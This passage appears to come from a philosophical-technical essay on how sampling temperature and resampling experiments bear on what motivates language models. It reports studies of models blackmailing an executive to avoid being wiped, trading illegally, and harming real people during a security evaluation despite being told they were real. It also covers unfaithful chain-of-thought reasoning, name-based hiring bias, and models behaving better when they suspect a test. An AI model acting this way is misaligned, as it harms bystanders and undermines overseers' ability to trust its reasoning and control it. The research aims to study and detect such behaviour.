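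With a threshold of 97%, the model still never approves without the mention. With the mention, refusal falls just short of the threshold, so approval remains possible at 4%, and any measure based on ratios gives the mention an infinite effect. A threshold of 75% causes a similar problem for the ordinary request, because the mention makes approval certain. Approval stays at 60% without the mention, but with it approval rises to 80% and passes the threshold alone.

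The log-odds rule fails under truncation, because a probability of zero has no finite log-odds. Many systems also apply the temperature before the threshold, so changing the temperature can change which tokens are cut. At a temperature of 2, the late request's approval rates of 9% and 17% are both high enough to survive a 95% threshold, so raising the temperature would reveal a consideration that was hidden at 1. Pietsch's *Nothing New Under the Sun* gives the usual reason for truncation, that very improbable tokens may lead to nonsense. But the procedure uses only a token's probability, so it can't distinguish a nonsensical continuation from a rare act of leniency.

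### Experiments that vary the temperature

The largest effects come from an insider-trading test. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave seven models a published scenario in which an AI agent could trade illegally. They ran each model 300 times at each of eleven temperatures between 0 and 1, with no top-p truncation. DeepSeek V3.1 traded illegally in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6, then less often at higher temperatures. Qwen3 235B went from 1.7% to about 30%. Mistral Small stayed between 59% and 76%, declining slightly as the temperature rose. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B almost never traded illegally at any temperature.

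DeepSeek's curve rises and then falls, so it could not come from a single choice between two tokens, where raising the temperature would move the rate steadily from near 0% towards 50%. When an agent writes a whole reply, the temperature can act at many points, as in the two-step example, so a rise followed by a fall is possible. The experiment measured how often the models broke the rules, not the effect of any one consideration. Still, an investigator who ran DeepSeek only at temperature 0 would see it refuse to trade nearly every time, while one who ran it only at 0.6 would see it trade about half the time.

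In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney, given facts such as their ages, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model answered 14 questions in the same conversation, and the researchers repeated this 60 times at a temperature of 1. The models were much more consistent than people. Between 0.2% and 6% of their answers went against the majority choice, compared with about 17% of human answers. When a model already makes the same choice at least 94% of the time, even a strong consideration in favor of that choice would add only a few percentage points.

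When Dickerson and colleagues repeated the questions at temperatures of 0 and 2, some of the majority choices changed. Temperature alone cannot reverse the majority in a single choice between two tokens, because it never changes which token is more probable. But the models could see their earlier answers, so an unusual answer to one question became part of the prompt for the next.

Comparisons between conditions hold up better than the rates themselves:

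- In simulated societies of agents, *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) measured how much more the agents contributed when they first had to state their expectations. The effect was positive for every family of models at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0.
- GPT-4o bid in seven kinds of auction at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025). The order of the auctions, from those where its bids were furthest from the theoretical optimum to those where they were closest, stayed almost the same.
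- *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tried 144 combinations of temperature and truncation settings on published experiments in business decision-making. Models confirmed the original hypotheses about equally often at every temperature, although the distribution of their answers changed.

None of these experiments showed the kind of reversal that the example of the ten sympathetic openings shows is possible. But they mostly used numerical answers, which can be worded in only a few ways. It seems reasonable to trust the direction of a measured effect across moderate changes in temperature, but to trust its size only at the temperature where it was measured.

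*EMNLP* (2025), a study of 14 models playing the role of teachers, found that temperature had a limited influence on their moral reasoning, and that the language of the test and the model's reasoning mode mattered more.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that the majority's pull on an agent's opinion was nearly as strong at a temperature of 0.5 as at 0.1 or 0.2. The researchers estimated this pull by measuring how often an agent adopts an opinion as more of the other agents hold it, then fitting a curve of the same shape as the two-option softmax. If each answer had come from one draw with fixed logits, the pull should have been five times as strong at 0.1 as at 0.5. The variation in answers must therefore have come mostly from something other than the sampling draw, perhaps from differences between the agents' prompts.

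### Why a temperature of zero still gives different answers

At a temperature of zero, DeepSeek broke the rules in about 16 of 300 runs. If it were exactly deterministic, it would have broken them in every run or in none. The variation arises because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$, which produces 0. Doing the subtraction first produces 0.1.

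The post, by Horace He, attributes the differing results to batch size, which depends on how busy the server is and changes the order of the additions. It rejects the common explanation that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, because the same computation on the same batch of requests gives exactly the same result every time. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed controls only the sampling.

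To measure the effect, the laboratory asked Qwen3 235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the laboratory rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 texts were the same. The deterministic software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, its best version took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software.

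Rounding errors matter only when the leading tokens are nearly tied. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, give the example of a recipe where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. If the order reverses, everything the model writes afterwards may differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in models that reason at length, because a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of thought. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) examines training a model to keep the probabilities of its leading tokens further apart.

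Verdicts change less often than wording does. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested ten model configurations on 100 moral scenarios, three times each. Depending on the configuration, the yes-or-no judgement varied on 0 to 7 scenarios, and some variation occurred even at temperature zero.

Even with perfect arithmetic, a tiny influence can change the top answer when two answers are nearly tied, which is the problem Siegel and colleagues identified in the flip test. Suppose the logit gap is −0.0005 and a misspelling adds 0.001. At a temperature of 0, the misspelling changes a refusal into an approval, but at a temperature of 1 it raises the approval rate by only a fortieth of a percentage point. With rounding errors, the batch can also change the outcome, so a customer's refund could depend on how many other people were using the service, which nobody would call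 the model's reason.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that rounding also affects sampling at higher temperatures, since it changes the probabilities themselves. But at a temperature of 1, a 0.001 change in the logit gap changes an approval rate by at most 0.025 percentage points, which is too little to matter for a typical resampling experiment.

### Which setting speaks for the model

The simplest option is to judge the model at the setting the company uses, since that setting determines the replies customers get. Libert and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate the model together with its sampling settings, its tools and the software around it, because the same weights can produce agents that differ in moral competence. Beckers goes further, saying that different settings "effectively correspond to different LLMs". On that view, lowering the temperature replaces one agent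 with another, so it makes no sense to ask which setting reveals the underlying model's reasons.

This is a sensible convention for defining counterfactuals, but it's less convincing about motives when the reply is a single token. The network processes the bereavement in the same way at every temperature, and it would be odd if changing a setting that applies only afterwards could give the model a new motive. Beckers's remark is more convincing for longer replies, because the temperature affects the reasoning the model goes on to write. In the two-step example, the bereavement leads to a lenient approach in 73% of runs at a temperature of 1 and in 88% at 0.5, so the system does act on leniency more often at the lower temperature.

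Customers can no longer choose the temperature for some recent models. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* explain that those Anthropic models ignore the temperature, top-p and top-k settings. The developer Vincent Schmalbach reports on his blog that two Google models ignore them too. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends keeping the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse reasoning. A fixed temperature is a less arbitrary choice of setting, but it also prevents outside researchers from testing which of their findings depend on temperature.

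Others would say that the model's own distribution is the one at a temperature of 1. Pietsch notes that developers typically apply the temperature when a model generates text, not when they train it. Training adjusts the logits so that softmax gives good probabilities without dividing by a temperature, and every other setting distorts them. The number 1 is special only because of how the model was trained. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of how the models work, treats the training temperature as the developer's choice and notes that the temperature for generating text often differs.

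The best-known argument against the opposite extreme, a temperature of zero, comes from Joshi and colleagues. They say that a language model computes a distribution over replies, and that keeping only the most probable reply hides what the model is like. In their experiments, testing a single deterministic reply made models look safer than they were, because rare harmful replies appeared only with repeated sampling. This is a strong argument against using a temperature of zero to find out what motivates a model, but it doesn't favour 1 over 0.7. It is also less relevant to a company that always uses greedy decoding, since its customers would rarely see those replies.

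It is also somewhat unclear what the distribution at a temperature of 1 represents. Pietsch thinks a model should output probabilities partly because a text leaves out relevant facts, such as the speaker's psychology. On that reading, an 80% probability of approval might be a forecast that four out of five clerks would approve, rather than a strong inclination to approve. This reading is a better fit for a model trained only to predict text than for one later trained on its decisions.

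The remaining option is to drop the temperature and use the weight, $w$. This seems the best answer for single-token replies, since the bereavement's weight is 1.0 whether the company samples at 0.2 or 2, and whether or not the mention changes the most probable choice. But the weight measures strength only relative to the scale of the network's logits. If a second network had logits twice as large and the company ran it at twice the temperature, the two systems would behave identically, although every weight in the second would be double.

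*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* provides evidence of such a scale in Nemotron and Qwen. The researchers fitted a number that governs how each model's stance on a case translates into a logit gap between its answers. It was between 0.27 and 0.30, well below the sampling temperatures of about 1 that they recovered from the same models. Comparisons within one model avoid the problem. If the bereavement adds twice as much to the logit gap as a receipt does, that ratio holds at every positive temperature.

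A consideration has no single weight in a long reply, because each token has its own logits and the consideration may affect hundreds of them by different amounts. To find out whether the bereavement influences the replies of a model that reasons in writing, an experimenter has to resample whole replies at some temperature. The deployed temperature is the natural choice, and repeating the test at a second one checks whether the direction of the effect persists.

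## What resampling experiments show about the reasons models give

Suppose the refund model writes in its chain of thought that the customer has just lost her father and deserves some leniency, then approves the refund. The model has given a reason, but it might have approved the refund without writing that sentence. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such statements by deleting them from a model's chain of thought and resampling everything that came after.

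### Deleting a stated motive

The main case is a blackmail scenario adapted from research at Anthropic. The model plays an AI assistant at a fictional consulting firm and learns from the company's emails that a new technology chief will wipe the assistant at 5 p.m. that day, and that he is hiding an affair. In some runs, the model threatens to expose him.

Macar and colleagues used four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B, at a temperature of 0.7. For each model they collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail, and reran the model 100 times from each sentence onward. Another model sorted the outcomes into six kinds, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

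Their first measure of a sentence's importance keeps the chain of thought up to the sentence $S_i$, lets the model write a new sentence $T_i$ in its place, and uses only the reruns in which $T_i$ differs from $S_i$ in meaning. It then compares the outcomes of those reruns, $A'$, with the outcomes when the original sentence stays, $A$:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

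$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of the first distribution's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. If deleting a sentence lowered the refund model's approval rate from 80% to 60%, the divergence would be about 0.10, compared with about 0.001 for a drop from 80% to 78%.

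This measure has a flaw, because a model that loses a sentence often writes the same thing a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore measured what they call resilience. They resampled from the deleted sentence and looked for the new sentence closest to it in meaning. If the two were similar enough, they resampled again from that point, and so on until the idea stopped coming back. The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survived. Their second measure of importance uses only reruns in which nothing similar to $S_i$ appears at any later position $j$:

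$$\text{importance}{+}{+}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid \forall j \ge i:\ T_j \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Declarations of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest sentences to remove in all four models. They lasted one to four rounds. Removing them for good barely changed the outcome, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. At a blackmail rate of 80%, that would be a shift of two or three percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan mattered more. Under the first measure, every category of sentence had roughly the same importance. Macar and colleagues also added statements about survival to chains of thought, which had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

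The researchers suggest that the declarations rationalise the models' behaviour rather than cause it. They call the result a null finding and say it does not settle whether current models act to preserve themselves.

### What the deletion left in place

That caution is justified, because deleting a sentence that states a reason can leave the consideration itself in place. The emails about the wipe stayed in the prompt throughout. Similarly, if an experimenter removed the sentence about the father from the refund model's reasoning but left the bereavement in the customer's request, the bereavement could still influence the answer directly. To test the threat of shutdown itself, an experimenter would have to rewrite the emails so that nobody planned to wipe the assistant, keep the affair, and compare the blackmail rates.

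The motive also remained in other sentences. The labelling rules put plans that stressed survival in the self-preservation category, but one of the examples of an ordinary planning sentence is a plan to threaten exposure unless the technology chief "cancels the wipe". That plan states the model's aim, so the experiment removed general declarations about survival but left the aim in the plans.

The high score for planning sentences is less informative than it looks, because planning to send a threatening email is already most of deciding to send one. We would not explain why a driver signalled a turn by saying that he had planned to. The second measure probably exaggerates the effect too, because it selects reruns by what the model writes later, and a run that never includes a plan to threaten anyone will, almost by definition, not include blackmail.

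The result is also limited because Macar and colleagues started only from chains of thought that had ended in blackmail. This suits the question of what influenced the model in those runs, but it doesn't show how often a model says it must survive and then accepts the shutdown. Late in such a chain, blackmail may also be nearly certain whatever the next sentence is, which would make every sentence look unimportant. This can't be the whole explanation, because planning sentences from the same chains scored higher.

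The study gives the process view some support by showing that a consideration can appear in a model's reasoning and have very little effect, and it provides a way to check for this. It doesn't show whether the threat in the prompt raised the probability of blackmail, because the prompt never varied. It also doesn't help settle the dispute about the same run, because every rerun used fresh random numbers.

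### Influence without mention

A model's reasoning can also omit something that affected its answer. In their second study, Macar and colleagues gave a smaller DeepSeek model multiple-choice exam questions. The model answered each question 100 times with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than ten percentage points. For each, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

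Macar and colleagues then moved the reasoning into a prompt that contained no hint. They pasted in the first sentence and sampled 100 completions, then the first two sentences and another 100, and so on to the end. The more of the reasoning they transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The word "Wait", which often marks the point where a model reconsiders, also appeared 30% less often in hinted chains of thought. The researchers call this nudged reasoning. On their account, the hint slightly biases many small steps, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check, rather than making the model secretly settle on the answer and then invent an argument.

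The ten-point cut-off for selecting questions is close to the limit of what 100 runs can detect. When a rate is near 50%, the difference between two samples of 100 has a standard error of about seven points, so about 7% of questions on which the hint had no effect would pass the cut-off by chance, or about 35 out of 500. The wrong answer would often be rarer than that to begin with, and at a base rate of 10%, fewer than one such question in a hundred would pass by chance. Even so, the measured rises on the selected questions are probably larger than the true ones, because chance helped some of them pass. Running the selected questions again would correct this.

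The gradual rise is also weaker evidence about hints than it appears, because any argument for answer B makes B more likely when pasted into a prompt, whether or not a hint inspired it. The transplants show that the text itself makes the answer more likely. Measuring how much of the slope comes from the hint would require transplanting chains of thought that reached the same wrong answer without a hint, then comparing the two curves. The lower frequency of "Wait" is better evidence on this point because it comes from comparing hinted with unhinted reasoning.

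Calling these chains of thought "unfaithful" also assumes a view about when a consideration is a reason. Suppose a hint raises the rate of answer B from 20% to 32%. If the sampling noise stayed fixed, about 62% of the runs that answered B with the hint would have answered B without it. A chain of thought that argues for B without mentioning the hint may come from one of those runs. On the probability-raising view, the hint moved the model in every run that answered B, so a chain of thought that leaves it out always omits a reason. On the process view, leaving it out might be accurate, because the hint may have had no effect in that run.

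But nudged reasoning is also difficult for the process view. Approvals in the earlier refund example were easy to sort, because each run either reasoned from the bereavement or considered only the receipt and the date. If a hint works by making a model slightly less likely to reconsider at each of fifty points, there is no single step at which the run uses the hint. Fenton-Glynn's test could be applied to all fifty steps together, but a reader couldn't tell the result from the written reasoning alone.

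An influence of this kind also doesn't have to be a motivating reason. A professor's opinion is evidence, and a model that gave it weight as evidence would be treating it as a reason. But if the hint merely made the model check its work less often, it would be closer to the subliminal influences that Schlosser excludes. The experiment does not distinguish these cases. One could test for the difference by attributing the same opinion to someone who is usually wrong and seeing whether the effect disappears.

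### Names on a résumé

The third study concerns a consideration that the model should ignore. Qwen3-8B, a small model, read a résumé for a mid-level IT job and decided whether to offer an interview. Only the name on the résumé changed, to suggest a man or a woman and a White or a Black candidate. Macar and colleagues ran every prompt in an existing collection 100 times and found eight whose answers varied enough to study. On average, 46% of the answers to those eight prompts favoured an interview.

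For each résumé and name they generated 500 chains of thought and resampled once from every sentence. They grouped similar sentences into clusters, and defined the effect of a cluster $C$ as the average change in the chance of a yes when the model writes one of its sentences:

$$\text{Effect}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{s_i \in C}\big[\,p(\text{yes} \mid s_1,\dots,s_i) - p(\text{yes} \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\,\big]$$

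Here $s_1,\dots,s_i$ are the sentences written so far. Unlike the KL divergence, this figure has a sign, so it shows whether a sentence made a yes more or less likely. One of the sentences that most favoured a yes was "But the question is whether to interview", apparently because it reminds the model that the decision is only about an interview. On one résumé, that sentence raised the chance of a yes by about six points. Noting that a candidate spoke both English and Spanish lowered the chance by about six points.

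The formula compares each sentence with what the model might otherwise have written at that point, which produces some odd results. "So maybe he's overqualified" reads like a reason against the candidate, but on four of the eight résumés it raised the chance of an interview by about one percentage point. This could happen if the model would otherwise have written that the candidate was far too senior, since the tentative "maybe" would hurt his chances less. Effects this small could also be noise. "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a refusal 99% of the time but has almost no effect by this measure, because the earlier reasoning had already settled the answer.

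The researchers then compared the two names with the largest gap in interview rates, those of a Black woman and a White man. Sentences that favoured an interview tended to appear more often with one name than with the other. The correlation was 0.25, so a sentence's effect accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how its frequency differed between the two names. In a separate regression, the sentences a model wrote accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect, and the result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. Because this regression did not use resampling, it can't distinguish a sentence that pushed the model towards a decision from one that merely announced it.

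Resampling can reveal an effect only when decisions vary. If the model interviewed a strong candidate every time under any name, resampling would show no effect, even if the name had shifted the log-odds. The findings therefore apply to borderline candidates, who are most likely to lose an interview because of their names.

The probability-raising view accounts for these results more easily than its competitors. Changing the name alters the interview rate when everything else in the prompt is fixed, and this can happen even if no single chain of thought reveals it. The sentences in the chains of thought also show part of how the name affects the decision. But the study cannot show which rejected candidates would have got an interview under another name, and it does not settle whether this kind of prejudice counts as a motivating reason.

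### Putting words into the model's reasoning

Researchers can also add sentences to a model's reasoning. Macar and colleagues compared two ways of doing this in the blackmail scenario and a related one about whistleblowing. In one, they inserted a sentence expressing doubt or an ethical concern that they had written themselves or taken from another chain of thought. In the other, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model at that point and used one that expressed the same thing. The sentences from the first method had little effect on the final decision, while the sampled sentences had much larger effects, with some eliminating blackmail altogether.

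Using a sentence that the model produced does not reintroduce the barometer problem, because the experimenter has fixed the prompt and the text so far, which are the model's only inputs. The sentences drawn from elsewhere probably failed because they did not fit the context. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of the handwritten sentences had no visible effect even on the next line or two of reasoning, compared with 11% of the resampled ones. On mathematics problems the pattern reversed, with 9% of the handwritten sentences and 32% of the resampled ones having no visible effect.

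*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) is a large benchmark that tests whether models' reasoning is faithful by inserting text into it. It contains 7,186 problems in areas such as mathematics, law and computer code, each with a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The benchmark places this argument at the start of the model's own reasoning and lets the model continue. A model counts as faithful only if its replies with and without the insertion each consistently support one answer or explain any switch to another, and if the insertion changes the conclusion of its reasoning or its final answer.

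Twelve open-weight models failed on 49.7% of the cases. The scores ranged from 26% for Magistral Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. In most failures, the model continued from the flawed argument and then reached a different conclusion without explaining why. Faithfulness was lower in models trained further with reinforcement learning after supervised training. It fell from 60% to 46% for one pair of MiMo versions and from 61% to 51% for Olmo 3. Han and colleagues point out that this training usually rewards a correct final answer rather than coherent reasoning.

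These results are evidence against treating a model's written reasoning as a reliable record of how it reached its answer, which is a reason for caution in applying the process view by reading transcripts. They are much weaker evidence about motivating reasons, because *RFEval* changes the reasoning and leaves the question alone, so it never tests whether a consideration in the prompt influenced the model. *RFEval* also ran every model at a temperature of zero and counted an insertion as influential only if it changed a conclusion. This is the flip test, and it has the same fault that Siegel and colleagues identified.

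### Explanations that predict behaviour

Another way to judge an explanation is by what it lets someone predict. If a model says it approved a refund because of a bereavement, a reader should be able to predict what it would do without the bereavement. Researchers call this property simulatability, and they usually have a second model, the simulator, make the predictions.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models to do better on this test. They add a cue to a question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor prefers one of two answers, and run the model with and without it. The simulator sees the question with the cue, the model's reasoning and its answer, and has to predict the answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right.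 Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the misleading ones less likely. The method rewards the model for saying that it deferred to the professor when this changed its answer, and for not saying so otherwise, but it does not discourage the deference itself.

The score is the geometric mean of two shares, the influenced answers that the simulator catches and the uninfluenced answers that it correctly leaves alone. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the score rose by 31 to 48 points after training on four sets of questions. On one of them, a test of logical entailment, the simulator caught 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with fewer than 3% false alarms. A simulator that saw only the answers did no better after training than before, so the improvement came from the reasoning text.

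In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and says she thinks it was not. Before training, the model agreed with her without mentioning her opinion. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to fit her view, and then gave the same answer as before. Training may have changed how the model reaches its answer as well as improving how it reports its reasons. Her opinion now influences the answer through a new written step, so the new text could be accurate partly because it changed the process it describes.

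The improvement was mostly limited to the kind of cue used in training. When the researchers replaced the cues with general variations on a question, such as asking about a different mineral, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. Training on cues that favour an answer also helped little with cues against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts's training raised the larger Qwen3 model's score from 34% to 72% on questions with cues in favour, but only from 53% to 57% on questions with cues against. A model with general knowledge of its own reasons should not have this trouble, since a reason against one of two options is a reason for the other.

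Others have tried related methods in 2026, with mixed results:

- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanation helps a predictor on related cases, using data such as heart disease records. Explanations helped for every model it evaluated.
- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts with five simulators of different strengths. Untrained explanations gave no help. Explanations from trained models helped weak simulators and misled strong ones, because they made confident and specific predictions that were often wrong.
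- *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for mentioning a factor exactly when that factor influenced its decision.
- *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains models to predict their own answers to altered prompts without writing out any reasoning. The trained model predicted its own behaviour better than it predicted the behaviour in its training examples, although its behaviour had changed in the meantime.
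- *Self-CTRL* (2026) compares what a model says it would do with a class of requests, such as those that involve discrimination, with what it does when it gets one.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model acting as simulator can succeed without using the explanation, for instance by working out the answer itself. Hase and Potts reduce this risk for their general variations by keeping only questions on which the simulator and the model disagree about the right answer.

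A more basic limit is that Hase and Potts mostly used greedy decoding, so they counted a cue as influencing an answer if it changed the model's top choice. Under greedy decoding, the refund model approves the refund with or without the bereavement, so training it this way would teach it to say that the bereavement made no difference. That explanation would be wrong if the company sampled at a temperature of 1.

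The remedy would be to train models to report rates. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a similar procedure for confidence. A model states its chance of answering a question correctly, and the trainer compares this with its success rate over repeated samples. The refund model could likewise state how often it approves such requests with and without the bereavement, and the trainer could check both rates against 1,000 runs of each.

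On the probability-raising view, the forecasts of a model that passed this test would cover most of what there is to know about its reasons. Defenders of the process view would want more, because a model can forecast its approval rates perfectly and still be wrong about what happened in the run the customer saw. Good forecasts also do not show that a consideration worked as a reason, since a model could forecast the effect of a misspelling equally well.

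### Replays of a real incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity evaluation during which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took harmful action against people who had no part in the test. The model's reasoning described these people as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this belief explained its actions. They replayed the situation in a closed simulation that could not affect anyone. At a critical point, they edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it whether continuing would harm someone real.

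The two procedures gave different results. After about four additions, the model usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was outside its task. But the additions did not lower the rate of harmful conduct, and even with all sixteen, the model continued in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to proceed, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

If believing that nobody real was involved had allowed the model to go ahead, evidence against that belief should have made the conduct less common. The result counts against the stated belief as the explanation. It also fits Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it, since the model could state the consideration against its conduct without acting on it. The explicit instruction serves as a control, because it shows that text in the summary could change what the model did. With only 25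 runs, the true rate after the instruction could be from about 3% to 31%, but even the upper figure is far below the rate without it.

A rate that stays at 100% can hide a change in the underlying odds. The information that the target was real may have lowered the log-odds of harmful conduct without producing a single refusal. It may therefore have had some weight for the model, but too little to change its behavior, which is the more important finding for anyone deciding whether to deploy it.

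Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the wish to complete the task shapes the conclusions. They asked it and other models whether the target was real, and listed fifteen kinds of bad argument in the replies, all of which supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. A single bad argument could be an accident, and only many samples reveal that the errors all favour carrying on. This is a good argument for studying distributions when looking for motives, whichever view of reasons one holds. The pattern does not show which individual arguments the task distorted, and the researchers say their evidence about the underlying cause is indirect.

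Most of the other models the researchers replayed showed the same gap between what they said when asked and what they did. Newer Anthropic models behaved much better in a wider set of simulated tests, but they also recognised far more often that they might be in an alignment test. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from this. If a model holds back because it suspects a test, the harm to the other person is not its motivating reason, although its conduct looks the same. To separate the two reasons, an experimenter would have to vary the signs of a test while keeping the harm fixed, then vary the harm while keeping those signs fixed.
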